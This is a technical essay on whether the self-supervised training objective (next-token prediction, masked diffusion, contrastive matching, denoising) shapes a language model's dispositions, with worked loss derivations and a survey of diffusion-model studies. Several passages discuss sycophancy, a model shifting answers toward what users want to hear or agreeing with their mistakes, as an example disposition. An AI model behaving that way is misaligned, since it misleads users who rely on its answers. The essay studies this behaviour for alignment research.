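# How the self-supervised training objective affects a model's dispositions

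## Training objectives and dispositions

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text by repeatedly attempting the same exercise, usually predicting the next word. Developers can also have the network fill in blanked-out words, identify which two items belong together, or restore data that has been damaged with noise. The training objective is the rule that scores these attempts. It is self-supervised when the right answers come from the data itself, without human labels.

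Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, care about how a finished model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users or sounds more certain than it should. How much do these tendencies depend on the choice of self-supervised training objective?

For text, this question used to have little practical importance because nearly all leading language models share one training objective. These models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and they write one token at a time from left to right. Most of what researchers know about the behaviour of capable language models therefore comes from autoregressive ones. From that evidence alone, researchers can't tell which findings apply to language models in general and which are specific to next-token prediction.

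Text diffusion makes the question practical. A text diffusion model starts from a stretch of blanks or random tokens and refines the whole stretch over several passes, so it can settle many tokens at once. The main attraction is speed. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when these models began to match autoregressive ones at small scale. They have grown a good deal since:

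- In December 2025 Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, presented two open models from Ant Group and its partners, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Ant brought out a successor, LLaDA2.2, on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026).
- On 10 June 2026 O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced Google's open diffusion model. It has 25.2 billion parameters, uses about 3.8 billion of them at a time, and writes roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single high-end chip.
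- On 19 October 2026 the company Inception launched Mercury 3, a commercial model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* puts it at more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1.

Text diffusion models are less capable than frontier models. Inception compares Mercury 3 with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are built for speed, and Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model with as many parameters, or as much data and computing power, as the best autoregressive systems.

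LLaDA2.0 and DiffusionGemma both began as autoregressive models, which further complicates using them to study the effect of the objective. Google's team converted Gemma 4 after its post-training, using under 10% of the tokens that had gone into the original (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). A diffusion model initialised from an autoregressive one may well have inherited that model's dispositions along with its weights.

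### Pretraining and post-training

Before training, software splits text into tokens. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) split "I love the food here. It's amazing!" into ten tokens, counting each punctuation mark and the *'s* as separate tokens.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The network processes trillions of tokens under a self-supervised objective, which is feasible because the text itself supplies the right answer for any word that is hidden. By contrast, a system that learns to tell happy reviews from angry ones needs someone to label the reviews first. Pretraining produces a base model, which completes text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as if completing a worksheet.

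Post-training is all the training after that. It includes instruction tuning (training on example requests with good responses), preference training (pushing the model towards whichever of two responses raters preferred) and reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed at some task). Bie and colleagues describe this stage as the move from a "raw predictive engine" to an assistant.

Instruction tuning often reuses the loss from pretraining, so the two stages are less separate than their names suggest. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) reused the loss for iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that they trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. During instruction tuning, they kept masking random tokens in both the user's request and the response, and training the model to predict them.

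Their results also suggest how easily the effects of one training stage could be mistaken for those of another. As a base model, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on a set of standard tests, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model of similar size. After instruction tuning, it averaged 67.1 on a somewhat different set, while Qwen's assistant version scored 77.1. Someone who saw only the assistants might conclude that diffusion makes models weaker. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen had received and iLLaDA had not. That's plausible, but they didn't test it, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched.

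### Four families of objective

Xiao and Zhu illustrate more than a dozen objectives on the sentence "The kitten is chasing the ball." Four families are enough here.

| Family | What training hides | What the model sees | What it must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Everything to the right | The kitten is | A probability for every possible next token, with as much as possible on *chasing* |
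| Filling in hidden tokens | A random selection of tokens | The kitten ▢ chasing the ▢ . | Probabilities for each blank, favouring *is* and *ball* |
| Matching related items | Which candidate really goes with the sentence | The full sentence, plus "The ball rolls away swiftly." and "Birds eat worms." | A score for each pairing, higher for the true one |
| Removing noise | Which tokens are genuine, and what the others used to be | The kitten lamp chasing the seven . | The original sentence |

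An autoregressive model is trained to predict every token, so a seven-token sentence gives it seven predictions to learn from. A masked model is trained only on the hidden tokens, so it learns less from one pass over a sentence, a drawback that Bie and colleagues had to work around. However, it can use the words on both sides of a gap to predict what is missing.

The masking family has two branches, and the difference between them matters throughout. A masked language model, of which BERT is the best known, usually trains at one fixed masking rate. A masked diffusion model trains at every rate, from a single missing token to a completely blank sentence. Kuleshov and colleagues point to this varying rate as the main difference from BERT, and it is what turns a gap-filler into a writer. To produce the kitten sentence, the model starts from seven blanks and predicts all of them. A separate procedure,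 the sampler, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, perhaps *The* and the full stop, and the model predicts the rest again with those two in place. After a few rounds no blanks remain. (The field files this under diffusion because masking plays the part of noise.)

A contrastive objective, the usual form of matching, teaches a model to score true pairs above mismatched ones. The pairs can come directly from the data. For example, two adjacent sentences in a document make a true pair, and one of them combined with a sentence from elsewhere makes a mismatched pair. The model normally turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers, and scores a pair by how close the two embeddings are, so it never has to write anything.

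Noise removal suits images best, where continuous diffusion adds random numerical noise to the pixels and trains a network to remove it. Tokens have no "slightly noisier" version, so DiffusionGemma replaces them with random entries from the vocabulary, as in the table. Because any token might be a random replacement, the model can keep revising its earlier choices until the end of generation. Plain masked diffusion can't change a token once it has filled a blank.

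### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. Glass sitting on a shelf is fragile because it would break easily if someone dropped it. Similarly, a sycophantic model tends to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear without good evidence. Calling a model sycophantic is therefore a claim about how it would behave in many conversations, most of which will never take place.

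A disposition is different from an ability. A model may be able to add up a bill correctly and still go along with a customer who insists on the wrong total. Benchmark scores mostly measure abilities, so we can learn very little from the iLLaDA and Qwen figures about which model is more honest. A single fawning reply is also weak evidence of a disposition, because most samplers involve some chance. The evidence has to be the rate of such replies over many prompts that differ in topic and wording.

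A model's dispositions are harder to separate from the effects of its sampler. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model that writes "she sell". Both "she sells" and "they sell" would have been fine, and each word was a reasonable prediction for its own position. But the sampler fixed both words in the same step, so neither choice could depend on the other. A slower sampler would have avoided the mistake. Developers can test for such effects by keeping the weights and changing the sampler. If a tendency disappears, it came from the combination of the two and not from the model alone. Users always get the model and sampler together, so a harmful tendency that comes from the sampler can hurt them just as much, but developers can fix it without retraining the model.

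A disposition can depend on a trigger, as long as its description includes that trigger. Suppose a model agrees with its users' mistakes in chat format, with marked turns for user and assistant, but never does so when the same exchange appears as a passage in a story. The model is disposed to agree with users in chat, much as a glass is disposed to shatter when dropped. Chat covers a wide enough range of topics and people for this to count as a disposition, but it would be wrong to call the model agreeable in general. Most training on the chat format happens in post-training, so a tendency that appears only in chat is poor evidence about the effects of the pretraining objective. If the agreement depended on one exact wording of one question, it would be a quirk rather than a disposition. There is no sharp line between the two, so a report of such a tendency should include how wide a range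 of cases the researchers examined.

The other case is an embedding model, which produces no text. In a search engine, such a model might reliably rank pages that share the searcher's assumption above pages that correct it, whatever the subject. Its scores count as behaviour because they determine what people read, and a stable pattern in them is a disposition by the definition above. Calling this disposition sycophancy would be a stretch, because the model has no answer of its own to shift. If nothing used the scores, there would be only the embeddings, which are representations, or patterns of internal activity that encode an input. A representation may help to explain a disposition, but finding one does not establish that any behaviour follows from it.

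### Three routes from objective to behaviour

An objective could shape dispositions by determining what a perfect learner would learn. A network with unlimited capacity, data and training time would reach the lowest possible loss, so if different models minimise two objectives, the networks trained on them would differ even under these ideal conditions. Contrastive training differs from the text-writing objectives in this way, because a model can match sentences perfectly without being able to write one. Next-token prediction and masked diffusion are much closer, since a perfect learner under either would recover the same probabilities for whole texts. Any difference in behaviour between models trained on those two must therefore come from something other than what a perfect learner would learn.

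The training objective may affect what real networks learn first, or most easily. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure how much more compute diffusion needs to match an autoregressive model at predicting text. A diffusion model that treats the whole sequence as a single block needed 12.8 times as much. Models that work through the text in blocks, left to right, needed 9.6 times as much with blocks of 32 tokens, 5.9 with eight and 4.1 with four. (A more efficient architecture reduced the last figure to 3.0.) An autoregressive model in effect has a block size of one, so the gap shrinks as training gets closer to reading order.

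Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, offer the explanation that ordinary diffusion training treats every order of the tokens alike, and so does not exploit the strong left-to-right structure of language. When they added a next-token loss to their own diffusion training, the model's average score on coding and maths tests rose from 62.8 to 70.3, with the model still generating text by diffusion. They had started from an autoregressive model, which probably helped. Both teams measured prediction and skill. Their results show that objectives differ in what a network learns from a given amount of computing, but leave open whether its dispositions differ as a result.

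The remaining route is through how people use the trained model. The objective determines which samplers make sense, and the sampler determines whether the model can revise a word or write the end of a sentence before the middle. The sampler's effect can be sizeable. Wang and colleagues first scored their whole-sequence model the usual way, averaging over random orders of filling in the tokens, and got a compute gap of 17.8. They then scored the same weights in the order the sampler uses, most confident token first, which gave the 12.8 figure. Fu and colleagues ran one set of weights in two modes, and it averaged 70.6 when writing autoregressively and 69.8 when writing by diffusion.

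Experiments can in principle distinguish these routes. A difference that comes from the lowest point of the loss should persist through any amount of extra training. One that comes from ease of learning should shrink as budgets grow, though perhaps slowly, since Wang and colleagues still found a gap at three times the largest budget they had used to fit their curves. A difference that comes from the sampler should disappear when both models generate text in the same way. This last experiment is already easy to run, because DiffusionGemma and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can both generate text autoregressively with their existing weights.

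## What each objective rewards

In a toy dataset, nine texts in ten read "New York" and the rest read "Los Angeles". This dataset is simple enough that we can work out by hand what a perfect learner would output under each objective. Below, $p$ is a true probability in the data and $q$ is the probability a model gives. Logarithms are natural, so losses are in nats.

### Next-token prediction

An autoregressive model trains on cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gives to what actually occurred. For texts of $n$ tokens the loss is

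$$L_{\text{AR}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ means an average over texts from the data and the vertical bar means "given". If the model gave probability 0.9 to the word that came next, the loss on that word is 0.11 nats. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

Suppose the model predicts "New" as the first word with probability $q$ and "Los" with probability $1-q$. Its average loss on that word is $-0.9 \log q - 0.1 \log(1-q)$. This is lowest at $q = 0.9$, where it equals 0.325 nats. The loss is higher if the model is overconfident (0.470 at $q = 0.99$) or underconfident (0.693 at $q = 0.5$). "York" always follows "New" and "Angeles" always follows "Los", so a perfect learner predicts the second word with certainty, and that word adds nothing to the loss.

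The same holds for any data. Cross-entropy equals the data's own unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible predictions are therefore the true probabilities, which is why this loss favours calibration.

By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply to give the probability of the whole text:

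$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

A model that reads from left to right gives "New York" a probability of 0.9 × 1. A model that reads from right to left would learn "York" with probability 0.9 and then "New" with certainty, which gives the same 0.9. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that this holds for every fixed order of the tokens. If the model's probabilities are right, its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is the same for every order.

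### Masking at a fixed rate

A masked language model sees a text with some positions hidden. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\text{vis}}$ is everything still visible, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x, M}\left[\sum_{i \in M} \log q(x_i \mid x_{\text{vis}})\right]$$

This objective also uses cross-entropy, so the best output for each blank is the true probability of each word given the visible text. This holds only for the patterns of blanks that occur in training.

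If training hides one word at a time, the two-city world contains just four exercises: "New ▢", "Los ▢", "▢ York" and "▢ Angeles". Each has a single right answer, so a model can reach a loss of zero without any information about which city is more common. A world split evenly between the cities would produce the same answers, so this training doesn't determine the 0.9.

The example is extreme because no text connects the two cities. Suppose one text in a thousand changed from "Los Angeles" to "New Angeles". A model could then learn from "New ▢" that New York is 900 times as common as New Angeles, and from "▢ Angeles" that Los Angeles is 99 times as common. Dividing 900 by 99 gives roughly nine to one for New York over Los Angeles. Natural language has many such connections, but some are rare, and a model has to learn them precisely.

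Real masked language models also hide more than one token. T5, an early Google model, was trained with 15% of its text hidden, in stretches averaging three tokens. If training hides each word independently at that rate, both words of a city's name are hidden together about 2% of the time, often enough for the model to learn that New York is more common. A whole 20-word sentence would be hidden about three times in 100 quadrillion, so the model gets practically no training in writing from scratch.

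### Masking at every rate

Masked diffusion fills this hole by drawing a new masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1 for each training example. Kuleshov and colleagues give the loss as the one BERT uses, averaged over all rates and weighted by $1/t$:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, x,\, M}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in M} -\log q(x_i \mid x_{\text{vis}})\right]$$

The weight stops heavily masked examples from dominating just because they contain more blanks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide by the number of blanks instead. After averaging over $t$, both methods give each masking pattern the same relative weight.

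That average turns the loss into a weighted sum over every possible pattern of blanks. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, derive the weights. In a text of $n$ tokens, each prediction made with $m$ blanks counts

$$\frac{1}{n \binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

With two words, every weight is one half. The loss on the text "New York" is then half the sum of four terms:

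- $-\log q(\text{New})$, with both words hidden
- $-\log q(\text{York} \mid \text{New})$
- $-\log q(\text{York})$, with both words hidden
- $-\log q(\text{New} \mid \text{York})$

The top two add up to the loss of a model that writes from left to right, and the bottom two to the loss of a model that writes from right to left, so the masked diffusion loss is the average of the two. Kim and colleagues prove that, for text of any length, the masked diffusion loss equals the loss from predicting the tokens one at a time, averaged over every possible order. *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) accordingly treats autoregressive and masked diffusion models as members of one family that differ in generation order.

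A perfect learner under this loss outputs the true probability of every hidden token under every pattern of blanks. In the two-city world, it assigns probability 0.9 to "New" and 0.9 to "York" when both words are hidden, and probability 1 to the correct word when only one is hidden. Its average loss is 0.325 nats, the same as for next-token prediction.

However, a masked diffusion model has far more to learn during training. The seven-token kitten sentence gives it 448 prediction problems, counting every blank in every masking pattern, compared with seven for next-token prediction.

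Measuring these models is also complicated because the masked diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability of a text, as *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model that fills blanks in random order can produce the same text in many orders. The loss averages the logarithms of the text's probabilities under these orders, and that average can't exceed the logarithm of the average probability. The two are equal when every order gives the text the same probability, which is the case at the optimum.

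### Filling several blanks at once

So far the sampler has filled one blank at a time. The speed of diffusion models comes from filling several, and this introduces an error that no amount of training removes. With both words hidden, the perfect learner gives "New" 0.9 and "York" 0.9. Each figure is correct. If the sampler draws both words in the same step, it draws them independently:

| City | True frequency | One blank at a time | Both at once, random draws | Both at once, likeliest words |
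|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 90% | 90% | 81% | 100% |
| Los Angeles | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Los York | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Random draws produce an impossible city 18% of the time. Always taking the likeliest word avoids this, but then Los Angeles never appears.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) proves that even an ideal model has a minimum error when it fills blanks in parallel. This minimum depends on the conditional total correlation, which measures how strongly the tokens filled in the same step depend on one another. The minimum error is zero if the sampler fills one blank at a time, and 0.325 nats in the two-city world if it fills both blanks together.

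That number understates the problem because it is an average over real texts. The error is infinite when averaged over what the model writes, because some of the cities it names have a true probability of zero. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, recommend checking both averages, since parallel samplers can score well on one while often producing nonsense.

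Kang and colleagues also analyze list-editing tasks, where the results are hard to predict from how difficult the tasks look. A model can safely fill several positions at once when copying a list, because the input fixes every item. When it shuffles a list this way, two positions may receive the same item, so with ten items and two positions filled per step, even a perfect model succeeds only 25% of the time. When the team fine-tuned a diffusion model called LLaDA 1.5 on shuffling, its accuracy followed the predicted decline as lists grew longer.

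Waiting for high confidence solves the shuffling problem but can cause a different one. Suppose the task is to replace one item, chosen at random, in a list of ten, so each position has a 90% chance of keeping its item. A sampler that takes the most likely token wherever confidence exceeds 80% will fill all ten positions at once and replace nothing. The list is then certainly wrong, even though 90% was the correct confidence for each item.

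Real mistakes can combine this error with ordinary prediction errors. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates parallel filling with a prompt whose answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, where the likeliest output is "Harry Wars". If those were the only two answers and the model's probabilities were exact, the more common title would be the likeliest output even with each word filled independently. The model's probability for at least one of the words must therefore also be wrong.

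Zhang and colleagues show that removing the error exactly requires checking and rejecting drafts, and that the expected computation grows exponentially with the dependence among the tokens. Methods that need less computation, such as blanking out doubtful tokens and trying again, can't guarantee the right distribution. Developers can also give up some speed to reduce the error. *Divide and Conquer* (2026) reports that two early open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, tended to generate one token per step to protect quality.

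### Matching pairs

A contrastive objective sets a multiple-choice question. Let $x$ be the first word of a city's name and $y$ the second. The model sees $x$ and $N$ candidates for $y$, of which one is the true partner and the rest are random second words from the data. It gives each candidate a score $s(x, y)$. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy of picking the true partner, here labelled $y_1$:

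$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(x, y_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x, y_j)}}\right]$$

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced this loss and derived its optimum. If candidate $i$ is the true partner, it came from $p(y \mid x)$ and all the others came from $p(y)$, the overall frequency of second words. Comparing the candidates on this basis, the probability that $i$ is the true one is proportional to $p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)$. The best score is therefore

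$$s^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ can be anything, because it adds the same amount to the score of every candidate for a given $x$ and so cancels out of the loss. The number of candidates doesn't change the optimum.

The ratio measures how much more likely the second word becomes once the first is known. "York" always follows "New", but it is also 90% of all second words, so its ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.11. "Angeles" always follows "Los" and makes up only 10% of second words, so its ratio is 10. The rarer city gets the higher score because "Los" is much more informative than "New" about the word that follows.

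Comparing scores across different first words requires some care because of the free term $c(x)$. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, is trained both to pick the caption for an image and to pick the image for a caption. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, show that training in both directions reduces the free term to a single constant shared by all pairs. Their result assumes that every pairing sometimes occurs, so it doesn't apply to the strict two-city world, but an occasional "New Angeles" would be enough to put both cities on the same scale. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) instead removes the ambiguity by adding an extra class to the multiple-choice question.

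Even with perfect scores, you would need to know how common each word is to reproduce the 90–10 split. This omission is deliberate. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label that sorts it into one of 1,024 categories contains only ten. Predicting every detail would waste most of a network's capacity if the goal is a useful summary.

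Averaged over the data, the logarithms of the two ratios come to 0.325 nats, exactly the error from filling both blanks in parallel. This is the mutual information between the two words, or how much knowing one helps predict the other. Contrastive training keeps this information and discards the word frequencies, while filling the blanks independently does the opposite.

Contrastive models can only approximate the ideal scores. The ideal score for an impossible pair such as "Los York" is minus infinity, but CLIP's scores are bounded. CLIP's scores also come from embeddings with a limited number of dimensions, and *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a theorem showing that such embeddings can't exactly reproduce the full table of log ratios if the table is complicated enough.

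### Removing noise

In continuous diffusion, the network receives a noisy version $\tilde{x}$ of a clean input $x$ and outputs an estimate $f(\tilde{x})$ of the original. The loss is the squared distance between $x$ and the estimate:

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\right]$$

Many clean inputs could have produced the same noisy input $\tilde{x}$. The output $f(\tilde{x})$ that minimizes the average squared distance to the clean input is $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$, the average of those clean inputs weighted by how probable each one is given $\tilde{x}$.

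In the two-city example, let New York be at +1 on a line and Los Angeles at −1. If the noise is so strong that $\tilde{x}$ reveals nothing, the best output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which matches neither city. If the noisy value is −1, exactly at Los Angeles, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best output is still 0.10, because New York is so common that it remains slightly the better guess. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best output is −0.99.

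This is why removing the noise from a very noisy image in one step gives a blur. The sampler takes a small step towards the blur, then estimates again with a little less noise, and over many steps it settles on one image. The averaging preserves the information about the data distribution. The gap between the best output and the noisy input, divided by the variance of the noise, equals the slope of the noisy data's log-density (Tweedie's formula). A network that gave the best output at every noise level would contain all the information needed to generate New York 90% of the time.

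Words can't be averaged, so a text diffusion model trained with random replacement tokens outputs probabilities for the original words instead. Suppose the noisy text is "New Angeles" and replacements are equally likely to be any of the four words. New York and Los Angeles then had the same chance of turning into it, so the noisy text favors neither city, and the ideal output gives New York a 90% probability of being the original text.

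### The shared optimum

The case for expecting similar behaviour from autoregressive and masked diffusion models goes as follows.

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the true probabilities, in every context that occurs in training.
2. Perfect next-token predictions multiply to give the true probability of a whole text. Perfect masked predictions, taken one blank at a time, do the same in any order.
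3. Two perfect learners with the same training data, one under each objective, would therefore give every text the same probability.
4. If both then write by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities, they produce any given kind of text equally often.

A disposition shows up as how often a model behaves a certain way across many texts, so the two models would have the same dispositions. Any lasting difference between real models must come from finite training, an architecture that can't represent the optimum, or the sampler.

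I would add two qualifications if this were a proof about all possible behaviour.

Two perfect learners can still differ in how they respond to unfamiliar prompts. No text in the two-city world begins with "York", so the loss doesn't constrain what either model writes after it, and their continuations could be completely different. Alignment tests often use unusual prompts on purpose. The models can also differ internally, since two networks can compute identical probabilities in different ways.

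Contrastive training doesn't share this optimum. With more training, its scores would approach the logarithms of 1.11 and 10, plus the free term, rather than the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A masked language model with a fixed masking rate shares the optimum for the patterns of blanks it was trained on, but may have learned little about other patterns.

### How close real models come

*Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) proposes a simple check for diffusion models, which compares the probability of a pair of words when one blank is filled first with the probability when the other is filled first. Perfect predictions would give the same probability in both orders, so a difference shows that the model has not reached the optimum. The strong left-to-right structure of language can't cause a difference alone. The difference has to come from imperfect learning, for example because the network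 is too small or has seen too few of the possible patterns.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains why a masked model's predictions can contradict each other. If the vocabulary has four words and every text is two words long, 15 independent numbers determine the probability of every text. A next-token model specifies exactly 15. A masked model specifies 24, even if it only fills one blank at a time, and nothing forces them to be consistent with each other.

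They tested this on pairs of words such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Any seven of the eight relevant probabilities determine the eighth, so they could calculate it and compare the result with the model's own value. For RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, the two values typically differed by a factor of about 2.2, and the larger version was hardly better than the smaller one. The contradictions also affect answers to questions. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, can answer a question directly or with the question's last few words hidden and then supplied again. Across pairs of such arrangements, its answers differed on an average of 14% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

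Autoregressive models pass this kind of test automatically, even when untrained, so passing isn't evidence of accuracy. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, avoided this problem by prompting autoregressive models to fill in blanks. These models were less consistent than masked ones, and the larger autoregressive models were less consistent than the smaller ones. But filling in blanks on request also depends on understanding the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about how closely next-token training approaches its optimum.

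Kim and colleagues tested this more directly for masked diffusion by scoring one model on ordinary text in different token orders. Its loss was 3.171 in reading order, 3.212 in a partly shuffled order and 3.245 in a random order. A perfect learner would have the same loss in every order. These losses are per token, so perplexity was about 8% higher in random order than in reading order.

Some orders may be too hard to learn with any practical amount of training. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product from the primes is multiplication. But if the mask hides the primes and leaves the product visible, the model has to factorise it, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on ordinary computers. Kim and colleagues show that similar trouble arises in much less contrived data. In one of their examples, some tokens are hidden causes and others indicate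 whether small groups of those causes satisfy a rule. Predicting the indicator tokens from the causes is easy, but at certain masking rates no efficient algorithm can recover the causes from the indicators, assuming a standard conjecture from statistical physics.

This matters for the word "lasting" in the argument above, because a difference due to finite training could persist at every feasible training budget if some masked predictions are computationally intractable. Autoregressive models would have the same problem with a text that states the product before the primes, but such cases are rarer for them when writers put causes before consequences.

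A good sampler can avoid many of the hard predictions. Kim and colleagues trained a small masked diffusion model on Sudoku and changed only the order in which it filled the cells. In random order, it solved 6.9% of puzzles. Filling the cell with the most confident prediction first raised this to 18.5%, and choosing the cell with the widest gap in probability between its two most likely digits raised it to 89.5%. An autoregressive model with seven times as many parameters solved 87.2%, and it had to be trained on the right order for each puzzle. Order would make no difference to a model that had reached the optimum of its training objective, so the spread in these results shows how far this one was from it.

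The choice of order also affects estimates of how far masked diffusion lags behind autoregressive models. When Turok and colleagues replaced the usual upper bound with the exact probability of a text under the order the sampler uses, the estimated extra compute needed to match an autoregressive model fell from about 16 times to nine. Two models that had learned the data perfectly would have the same perplexity, but on web text, with parameters, data and compute matched, a masked diffusion model called MDLM still had an exact perplexity of 21.9, against 17.5 for the autoregressive model.

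Token order affects how well a model learns to predict text, even when the objective is always next-token prediction. Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2-style models on neuroscience papers, with the text running forwards, backwards or in a fixed scrambled order. The scrambled models had much higher perplexity than the others, although in theory all three orders should give the same perplexity. The forward and backward models were nearly equal, but the forward ones were consistently a little better, and their advantage grew with model size across the three sizes tested. This is a reason not to assume that scale will always bring models closer to a shared optimum.

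Limited data causes a further departure, because a model that sees the same texts repeatedly can start to memorise them. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models on different mixtures of the next-token and masked diffusion losses. With 128 repetitions of the data, the purely autoregressive model learned fastest but then overfitted badly, while the pure diffusion model improved slowly but kept improving. With little repetition, models that used masked diffusion for 0.4% to 6% of their training outperformed pure diffusion models, even on tests that used context from both sides. It would be surprising for such a small share to be enough if the two losses had different optima. The result is consistent with a common optimum that next-token training approaches faster.

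## Separating the objective from data, architecture and starting weights

To find out how a training objective affects a model's behaviour, researchers would ideally train two models that differ only in the loss. Both would start from random weights, train on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture, and go through the same post-training. The researchers would then generate text from both with the same sampler, and repeat everything with several random seeds to check that the results weren't due to chance. No published comparison seems to do all of this.

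It is especially important to hold the training text fixed, because it can greatly change a model's dispositions even when the objective stays the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of their pretraining text discussed the behaviour of AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

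That fivefold drop is a useful comparison for any claimed effect of the objective. Two ordinary collections of web text would presumably produce a smaller difference, since Tice and colleagues added their documents on purpose. But developers often keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't check.

The network is hard to hold fixed because the loss usually determines part of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each position use information from other positions. A next-token model needs causal attention, which excludes later positions, because otherwise it would copy the next token from its input. A masked model can use context on both sides because the answer isn't in the input, and using only one side would discard half the context. So when researchers swap one loss for the other, they normally change the attention pattern too.

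Researchers have mostly used three designs:

| Design | Example | What stays the same | What differs besides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched training from scratch | Two new models trained on the same text | Data, tokenizer, most of the training recipe | Usually the attention pattern |
| Unmatched public models | LLaDA 8B and Llama 3 8B | Approximate size and architecture | Attention pattern, data, tokenizer, training recipe, post-training |
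| A converted model and its parent | Dream 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Most of the training history | Attention pattern, extra training |

Matched training gives the cleanest evidence, but it is expensive, so the models tend to be small. A small base model can't hold much of a conversation, which makes it a poor subject for tests of flattery or honesty.

Public models are large enough for such tests, but a difference between LLaDA and Llama 3 could come from anything listed in the last column. A similarity is more informative, because if LLaDA, which never trained on next-token prediction, shares a tendency with Llama 3, next-token prediction can't be necessary for it.

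Agreement between Dream and Qwen2.5 is much weaker evidence, because Dream started from Qwen's weights and may have kept the tendency from them. A difference would show that the conversion changed the tendency, but the cause could be the new loss, the new attention pattern or the additional text.

### Changing the loss without changing the attention

Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, kept causal attention under both losses. They shuffled the tokens of each text, labelled each token with its original position, and gave the network the position to predict next. Given only *ball* from the kitten sentence, for example, the network might have to predict the second word. The masked diffusion loss equals the average next-token loss over all possible orders, so this amounts to masked diffusion training with causal attention.

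With the same architecture, size and training text, the any-order model learned more slowly than the ordinary left-to-right one. A model trained with the same scrambled order for every text also learned much more slowly than one trained in reading order. Shuffling only within small blocks gave an intermediate result. All of these models used causal attention, so the type of attention can't explain the differences.

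The team then kept the any-order loss and compared causal attention with full attention. The causal networks were worse at predicting text. The team proposed that this was because a causal network's prediction depends on the order in which it receives the visible words, as well as on which words they are. For the seven-token kitten sentence, this dependence on order raises the number of prediction problems from 448 to 13,699. The gap closed when the team averaged the causal network's predictions over several orders of the same visible words.

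The loss and the attention pattern each have an effect, and an ordinary comparison of autoregressive and diffusion models mixes the two. Xue and colleagues used models of up to about 350 million parameters and measured only how well the models predicted text and how quickly they generated it. They did not test whether attention also affects dispositions.

### Two matched experiments that measured behaviour

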